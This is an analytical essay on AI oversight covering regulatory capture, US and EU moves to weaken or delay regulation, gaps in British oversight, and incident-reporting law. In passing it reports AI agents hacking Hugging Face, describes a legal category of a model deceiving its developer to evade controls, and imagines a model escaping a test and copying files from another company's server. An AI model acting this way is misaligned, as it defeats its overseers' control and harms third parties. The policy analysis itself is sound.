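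A testing body that depends on voluntary access to models could become cautious. Suppose AISI finds a serious weakness in Heron and wants to publish the result. Northgate could respond by giving AISI less time with its next model. AISI might therefore publish a milder account, or nothing, even if Northgate never made a threat. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats the first American testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the industry had persuaded the government to follow its lead.

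*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that AISI often keeps its results private and doesn't disclose whether companies acted on them. Fear of losing access would explain this secrecy, but so would AISI's stated reasons, security and intellectual property, since a published weakness can help criminals. AISI's 17 days without early access don't support the view that companies shape it either, because they began with a White House request.

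### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They define it as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should therefore do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong.
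2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The third requirement rules out the common shortcut, recommended by Stigler, of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Almost any regulation benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once the firms had complied. Viscusi argued that they stopped because the limits now kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss replied that the limits might have survived because the public liked them, or because American rules are hard to change.

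Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes could serve as a measure of the public interest. If a legislature has passed a law and the courts have upheld it, researchers can ask whether the regulator departed from it under industry pressure. This method should work reasonably well for the AI Office, which enforces a detailed act. It is much less useful for the American government's testing center, which has no comparable statute to enforce. The method also can't detect industry influence on the law itself.

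Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. For example, a rule might cost society $40 million and, without lobbying, bring benefits of $100 million. If lobbying reduces the benefits to $70 million, the rule is still worth having, so the capture is weak. If lobbying reduces them to $30 million, the rule costs more than it brings in benefits, so the capture is strong.

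Carpenter gave the FDA's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. This fits with Rost's high rating of the same regulation, because a regulator can give way to manufacturers on some points and still do more good than most regulators.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss thought the best-documented American case was probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business, but they had doubts about the proof even there. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture. When a case doesn't meet it, that is therefore weak evidence that companies have no influence, particularly in a field as young as AI.

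### Holding the AI evidence to the standard

Researchers have documented industry action better than anything else. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from civil society, including four from organisations in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

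| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through money, posts and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to prominent technologists | 7 |
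| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

The interviews partly meet the third requirement, because several experts had seen companies try to influence policy and could describe what the companies wanted. The interviews don't show that the attempts worked. The sample was not random, and the list may have prompted experts to mention channels they would otherwise have left out. Most experts did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts were more afraid that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler had in mind.

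The same interviews show that the first requirement is hard to meet. Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. A weak law could therefore look like a success to someone who cares most about innovation and like capture to someone who cares most about fairness.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for influence on what legislators believe by studying six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas that senators shared: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that the United States had to lead it in keeping with American values. Leach argued that these ideas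 made strict regulation seem impossible or unpatriotic and drew attention away from existing harms.

One of Leach's examples fits this account well. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Another example fits badly. An executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker used the same image, but he spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so he can't have picked it up from that testimony.

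Industry was also less dominant at the hearings than Leach suggests. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the paper's own list of all 21 witnesses classes only eight simply as technology industry, and five more as having a present or past connection to the industry. One of the most extravagant estimates of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed a public call to pause AI development. The study is useful evidence of what companies told senators, which bears on the third requirement, but it doesn't trace the senators' beliefs to the companies or identify a policy that changed as a result.

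Information capture is easier to measure in written comments. American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and must consider those comments before finishing a rule. They also request comments when they are only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI from ten federal agencies. It used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

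Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations each cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources in their comments as businesses of all kinds did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. This is evidence against the view that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with research. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, who included more civil society groups than companies.

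Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This is good evidence against one version of the theory, but not against others. A company's greatest advantage may be what it knows from unpublished tests, which need no citation and which nobody else can check. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, where they don't have to cite anything. The study didn't measure any effect on policy, so it addresses only the industry's action, not whether the other requirements are met.

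Yew and Judge come closest to showing a shift in policy. They argue that companies use safety techniques, and the language around them, to avoid existing laws and influence new ones. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said that neither company could see the other's identifiable customer data. Since many privacy laws cover only identifiable data, the companies could use the encryption to argue that those laws did not apply.

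Yew and Judge think that AI companies' statements about testing favour voluntary promises, because they make tests seem good enough to support a company's own policy but never a binding law. In their safety policies, AI companies promise to add protections when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level, and Anthropic's policy describes such tests as "strong evidence" of what a model can do. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also told governments that the science of testing is "nascent". In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

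A more charitable explanation is that a test can be good enough to warn a company's engineers but still too unreliable to decide whether the company should pay a fine. Yew and Judge argue that a real safety measure can also serve a company's political interests, not that the tests are useless or the companies are insincere. Their argument is plausible, but it makes intent very hard to prove.

Yew and Judge's best case involves the EU AI Act. In 2021 Google asked the Commission to make clear that the Act would not cover open-source software, and the final Act exempts open-source AI systems from many of its rules, except in certain cases such as high-risk uses. This change in the direction Google wanted largely meets the second requirement, although whether the exemption harms the public is disputed. But open-source software also helps researchers and small firms, who had their own reasons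 to want the exemption, and Yew and Judge don't show that Google's request was decisive.

Google also asked the EU to put privacy-protecting techniques ahead of some of the draft's requirements on data, but it did not get an explicit exemption for them. A researcher who looked only at the successful request would overestimate the company's influence. The same problem affects *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), for which Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles about major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. A catalogue like this can show that companies use many methods, but not how often those methods fail, because journalists have less reason to write about lobbying that achieved nothing.

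### Influence or expertise?

Much of this evidence has an innocent explanation. AI companies know more about frontier models than anyone else, so a sensible official would consult them and sometimes change a policy as a result. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. A regulator who refused to consult companies might demand a test that doesn't work or ban something harmless.

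One of their interviewees, a former staffer, gave an example that could support either side. Technology companies have helped to fund technically trained staff in Congress, and the interviewee thought this extra expertise sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The new staff may have explained why certain proposals would fail, or they may have absorbed the industry's outlook and passed it on. The proposals would disappear in both cases, so an outsider would find it hard to tell which had happened.

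Proponents of this view reply that officials can learn from companies without depending on them. Even accurate advice can mislead if the adviser chooses which facts to mention. The former staffer recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange, some of them former senior officials, mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. Someone with independent knowledge could separate the two. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers and more openness about lobbying. If an adviser with no stake in the outcome gave the same advice as the company, that would be good reason to think the company was offering expertise.

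This reply seems right, but it assumes that independent advisers exist. Many academics who study large models rely on companies for money or computing power. Carpenter has also warned that corporate funding can make universities less independent judges of capture. At a conference on fairness in computing, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a small group of people who were all very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. They were evidently still willing to criticise the industry, so a past affiliation doesn't determine what someone thinks. But a government that wanted advice from experts with no ties to AI companies would have few people to choose from.

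## The view that governments choose to weaken oversight

A government can weaken oversight without any company asking it to. Its leaders may believe that rules slow growth or give China an advantage, and may act on that belief openly or quietly. People who hold this view accept that money is short and that companies lobby, but they think these explanations understate politicians' responsibility, because a rich government that wanted better oversight could usually pay for it.

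### Loud and quiet ways to cut

Political scientists developed most of the theory by studying social and environmental policy. *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), edited by Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and Héritier, classifies dismantling strategies by whether politicians formally decide to cut something and whether voters are likely to notice. Suppose a law requires outside testing of models like Northgate's Heron, and a new government dislikes the law.

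| Strategy | Formal decision to cut? | Easy to notice? | What the government might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active dismantling | Yes | Yes | Repeal the law and announce it |
| Arena shifting | Yes | No | Hand the testing to a body with less power or less interest in it |
| Dismantling by default | No | No | Keep the budget fixed while the number of models triples |
| Symbolic action | No | Yes | Promise to sweep the law away, then change very little |

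A government can weaken a testing body with or without making a decision to do so. It can cut the body's budget, which politicians can hide in a long spending bill, or it can leave the director's post empty.

Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) explains how policy drift can be deliberate. American politicians repealed few social programmes in the late twentieth century, but the programmes came to protect people less well. Employers covered fewer workers with health insurance and replaced guaranteed pensions with savings accounts that could lose value. Legislators could have updated the programmes to cover these risks, but opponents of a larger welfare state blocked such changes, as when they defeated President Clinton's health plan in 1994.

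Drift appeals to opponents of a rule because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. In the United States, repeal usually requires approval from both houses of Congress and the president, while either house alone can block an update.

Politicians also prefer quiet methods because voters tend to punish losses more than they reward gains. The political scientist Kent Weaver used this pattern in 1986 to explain why politicians work so hard to avoid blame. With AI, the blame may come years later, after an accident, and a politician would then rather have failed to pass a law than have signed its repeal. But when a politician's own supporters resent a rule, the politician can claim credit for removing it and so has reason to publicize the change.

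### The revoked order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Under that order, Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described the revocation as ending his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

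Trump's removal of the reporting requirement was active dismantling, and also erosion, because the government had begun to collect the reports. The loss was probably modest, since Biden's officials had proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 but never finished them. Trump could end the requirement with only a signature because Congress had not written it into law.

### The attempts to override state laws

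Without a federal AI law, states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at these developers.

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws to the budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. By November, Republicans were looking for support for a similar measure, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

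In December 2025 Trump turned to methods that needed no vote. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Agencies had to consider whether they could give other grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws while the funding lasted. A state that agreed would keep its law on the books without enforcing it, and most residents might never find out.

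Trump gave three reasons for the order. He argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, particularly start-ups, and that some states would force models to give false answers to avoid discrimination. He also objected that state laws sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders.

The second reason became the basis of an unusual legal theory. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under this theory, if a state made a company adjust a hiring model to treat two groups more equally, and the adjustment made the model less accurate, the result might count as deceptive, and the state law would then conflict with the federal ban. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act gives way where it conflicts with federal regulation,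 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

Colorado had already changed its law by then. In 2024 it had passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which would have made companies assess and manage the risk of discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to get a state AI law struck down. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Under the new law, companies must tell people when AI plays a significant part in a decision about something like their job or loan. People can also ask for human review, but only where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC complained that the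 change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit may have pushed Colorado to weaken its 2024 law, but the state had already delayed the law after heavy criticism from industry and might have weakened it anyway.

In August, the Justice Department again backed xAI, in a fight over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). Trump's order had said that the national law he wanted should not override state child safety protections, but it did not exempt those protections from lawsuits.

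By late November 2026 the main attempts to override state laws were still the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and the FTC's proposed statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later version would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a "floor" instead, so that states could keep rules that protect people better. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override less likely.

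These attempts are strong evidence of what the administration wants but much weaker evidence that it has succeeded, since California's law is still in force. The order looks partly symbolic, because Trump promised to "check" state laws with tools that may not be able to do so. Blame avoidance doesn't explain the choice of tools very well, because Trump signed the order in public and took credit for it. He seems to have been avoiding Congress, where an open attempt had failed by 98 votes.

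### The "self-policing" pact

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to control and monitor what their models do, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the findings. The text left room for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

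Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the pact and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November his administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies' promises.

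Critics see the pact as a way of moving a public job into private hands. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. But no federal agency required outside audits before the pact, so it didn't take that job away from any of them. If the companies keep their promises, there will be more checking than before.

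The pact would still weaken oversight if it took the place of a law that Congress would otherwise have passed. It can't have caused the wider Senate negotiations to stall, though the timing looks suspicious. On the morning of the signing, before Trump had met the executives, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were already stuck. The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can prevent. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

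### Who is blocking Congress?

Two weeks before the pact, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both statements. The delay looks much like the drift Hacker described, because leaders who can stop a bill are saying that no bill is necessary.

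Trump's claim about existing powers is partly a legal question, which a court may soon have to consider. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI because its system broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They argue that the break-in violated a California law against computer fraud, and that it is no defense that the system acted on its own. If courts decided that such laws cover only break-ins that a person intended, the laws would miss a growing share of hacking, and legislators who refused to update them would be letting them drift.

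But not everyone who holds up a bill wants weak oversight. Some AI safety advocates and some Democrats disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants independent testing, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. Such a bill can fail because each side rejects the part the other side wants, even if most senators would accept some form of oversight.

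The administration has also built some oversight. In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants a permanent federal testing programme, said that the administration was already doing some of this work informally. This suggests that the administration prefers to punish misuse after it happens and to keep other checks informal, where the president can start or stop them without asking Congress. It doesn't fit a general wish to leave AI unsupervised.

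### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

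The Commission's official reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late and many countries had not set up their enforcement authorities. The second claim has good support. Every member state had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list contained only 8 of the 27 contact points, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). The list may exaggerate the problem, since a country could have had inspectors at work without appearing on it.

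Critics blamed the proposed delay to the EU's AI Act on pressure from industry and the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. By November the Commission had proposed the delay, and more than 120 civil society groups condemned its wider package of digital reforms as a historic retreat on rights.

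This reversal fits the critics' account well, but the standards were still unfinished during the same months. Pressure and unreadiness grew together, so the order of events can't show which of them caused the reversal.

The Omnibus also strengthened some oversight. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, and the European Commission says these bans apply from 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, including those built into the largest online platforms. The rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect large American companies, became enforceable on time. So if pressure explains the delay, it probably came more from European businesses that make or use high-risk systems than from frontier AI companies.

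The Commission's first version would have started the high-risk duties once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the two later dates as a limit. The final law has only the fixed dates, so companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early. That fits the official reason less well, but fixed dates also make planning easier, and many companies and governments wanted that certainty.

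Documents could settle more of this than public statements can.

| Document | What it would contain if unreadiness drove the delay | What it would contain if pressure drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission notes from summer 2025 | Officials first propose a delay after warnings from the standards bodies | Officials first propose it after meetings with companies or American diplomats, and look for reasons later |
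| Letters from national governments | Lists of missing staff and unfinished procedures | Complaints passed on from national industries |
| Calculations behind the new dates | The expected completion of the standards, plus time to adapt | A compromise with the two years that companies had requested |

Anyone can ask for such documents under the EU's access law, although the Commission may withhold papers about its internal deliberations. The documents could well show that officials were worried about the standards and also glad of an excuse to satisfy industry.

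Even documents that fully supported the official reason would not explain why the authorities weren't ready by a deadline that national governments had themselves agreed to. Missing it took no vote and attracted little attention, as one would expect of dismantling by default. But some governments may simply have been slow or short of experts. National budget records would help distinguish these explanations. If a ministry asked for staff and its own government refused, that is better evidence of a choice than if the ministry never found anyone to hire.

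### The problem of intent

Trump has been unusually frank about his aims, but even his statements don't prove everything his critics say. He wants AI companies to face few rules and says existing law can deal with wrongdoers. His order shows that he meant to remove rules, but not that he meant to leave dangers unchecked, which he would deny. Intent is harder to establish for most other politicians, who say far less about their aims, and for legislatures, where hundreds of members may block the same bill for different reasons.

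Hacker's work suggests a way to identify deliberate drift without knowing leaders' motives. A researcher can check whether leaders knew that a rule was failing, had been offered a workable remedy, and used their power to stop it. Federal policy in 2026 comes close to meeting all three conditions. The hacking incidents were public, several bills were available, and Trump, Johnson and Cruz opposed or blocked legislation. The least certain condition is whether the available remedies were workable. Johnson argued that advances in technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete, using the speed argument as a reason not to legislate. The European delay meets the conditions less clearly, because nobody has shown that leaders rejected a realistic plan to get the authorities ready in time.

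Supporters of this view also point to government spending. Trump said after the pact that the complexity of these models made them very hard for outsiders to examine. Supporters argue that if complexity were the real obstacle, the White House would be asking for much more money for CAISSI, the government's testing centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But Congress gave the centre the same amount under Biden, who wanted it to succeed, so a small budget alone is poor evidence of hostility.

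The view can also become too easy to confirm. If a budget cut, an empty post, a missed deadline and a failed bill all count as choices, nothing could disprove it. Its more careful supporters therefore have to accept that some events are evidence against it, such as leaders asking for stronger oversight powers and losing the vote. Whether a government chose to weaken oversight also affects the remedy. More money would help an overseer whose government wants it to work, but one whose government wants it weak would need things that a hostile minister can't easily take away, such as powers written into statute, a protected budget and a director with a fixed term.

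## The view that essential parts of oversight were never built

People who hold this view think that oversight functions that were never created are a bigger problem than ones that have been weakened. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British oversight of AI, most of them functions that nobody in Britain has ever had the power to perform. A larger budget or a more willing minister would help only slowly, because someone would still have to write the standards, train the auditors and pass the laws.

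### Ten gaps in Britain

The committee's list covers all three parts of oversight. The table groups the gaps by the part they mainly affect and uses Northgate's model Heron to show what each missing piece would do.

| Part of oversight | What Britain lacks | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Legal powers of access to models | Let AISI test Heron without Northgate's consent |
| Finding out | Independent verification of safety claims | Have an outsider check the test results Northgate publishes |
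| Finding out | Safety evidence before release | Make Northgate show that Heron is safe enough, so that others don't have to show it is dangerous |
| Finding out | Mandatory incident reporting | Tell the government when Heron causes harm or escapes its controls |
| Finding out | Enough protection for whistleblowers | Let Northgate's engineers report a hidden problem without losing their jobs |
| Judging | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Say how much help with a toxin is too much |
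| Compelling | Enough control over training, containment and internal use | Apply rules while Heron is still inside the company |
| Compelling | Power to restrict or halt deployment | Keep Heron off the market |
| Compelling | Enough safeguards for irreversible release | Require extra checks before Northgate publishes Heron's weights |
| Compelling | Adequate liability and redress | Let people whom Heron harms claim compensation |

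Several of the gaps depend on the one that concerns judging which risks are unacceptable, although half of them concern obtaining information. If Parliament gave a regulator the power to halt Heron without defining unacceptable risk, Northgate could challenge almost any order as arbitrary. A defined threshold would be equally useless if nobody had enough access to the model to test whether it crossed that threshold. The committee therefore thinks no single approach is enough and suggests combining targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

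The list is better evidence of what is missing than of why it is missing. The EU's AI Office has a right of access and can restrict a model, so a legislature can create such powers. Britain may lack them because ministers chose not to legislate.

### Many regulators and no coordinator

Two months earlier another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but that no single body coordinates them. The committee had held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions.

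Suppose an employer uses software built on Heron to flag workers for discipline, and the software wrongly flags a disproportionate number of Black employees. The data protection regulator could look at how the employer handled personal data, and the equality regulator could look at discrimination. Neither is responsible for checking whether the fault lies in Heron itself, or whether it also affects hospitals and banks. The worker may not even know that software was involved.

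The committee also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. This directly challenges the British government's position that AI should be regulated at the point of use. The employer in this example is easy to find and sue, but it can't retrain Heron, whereas Northgate can.

*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants an AI bill and a new independent regulator. The regulator would be the central contact for people with concerns about AI and would monitor harms. It could also set codes of practice and punish companies. However, a single regulator might know less about medicine than the medicines regulator does, and companies would need to influence only one body. A smaller coordinating office could fill the gap the committee identified without replacing existing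 regulators, but it would lack the power to stop a release.

### The standards that the AI Act relies on

European technical standards are the best test of this view, because the European Commission wanted them, helped pay for them and still didn't get them on time.

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as that people must be able to oversee them effectively. A company that sells hiring software might think it has complied if a recruiter can click a button to overrule it, while a regulator might think the recruiter also needs training and enough time to disagree. A harmonised standard would turn the requirement into specific technical and organisational steps that both could check.

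These standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. Once the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. A good standard therefore saves regulators a lot of work, but a weak one makes their job harder than it would be without a standard.

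The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas:

- risk management
- quality and governance of data
- record keeping
- transparency to users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check that a system complies

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that CEN and CENELEC missed. It then revised the request, but official documents give different dates for the new deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while slides from the standards committee in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give August 2026. The organisations missed both dates. In October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline, the Official Journal listed the first harmonised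 standard for the Act, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development.

In its slides, the standards committee blames the delay on the technical difficulty of the subject, the need for consensus among experts from more than 20 countries, and the many members who had never drafted a standard. Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, added that there were disputes over working methods and the rules on who could take part.

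The timetable was also very ambitious. The drafters had 23 months, and the Act itself was not final for the first 14. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission now wants to reduce that to four. At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would arrive in 2029, so the AI standards are fairly quick for the European system even though they are late by the Commission's timetable.

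To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts already active in it to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that some of the drafters expected the fast track to harm the process because fewer people would have a say.

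It is hard to write EU standards for AI both quickly and with broad participation, and participation matters because the standards determine what the law means in practice. European Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft the text. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU institutions, concerned the standards organisations' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the committee. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

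No harmonised standards are on the way for general-purpose models like Heron. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any, as European Parliament Research noted. The Commission instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry the legal presumption that harmonised standards do. Holding off on standards may be sensible, since one written in 2024 for testing frontier models would probably be out of date by now.

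### Who has to report an incident

The law on AI incidents is more developed than the standards. The EU and California both require companies to report some incidents, but their definitions exclude many of the most informative ones.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
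| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible fixes | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's frontier AI act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

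The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 will matter mostly from December 2027, when the main rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. It also depends on a working authority in each country to receive the reports, and some EU countries have been slow to designate one. For general-purpose models, the voluntary code of practice makes "undue delay" more definite by setting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

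California's law covers four kinds of incident. The first two are deaths or injuries caused by someone accessing a model's weights without permission, or by a developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Developers must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

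Suppose Heron breaks out of a test during its development, copies files from another company's server and loses its connection an hour later, and nobody is injured. Under the California law, Northgate would have to report this only if Heron had deceived its developers in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and Northgate would be the first to judge whether it had. The AI Act's definition might not cover the incident either, because the harm to property may be too small. The code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that might fit, but signing the code is voluntary.

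Such near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it kills someone. American aviation has collected confidential reports of them since the 1970s. But if every AI company had to report every odd test result, officials would receive far more reports than they could read, and engineers might stop looking for problems that create paperwork.

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements applied, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the business committee said it would examine incident reporting alongside the new protections in a cybersecurity bill (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade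 Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

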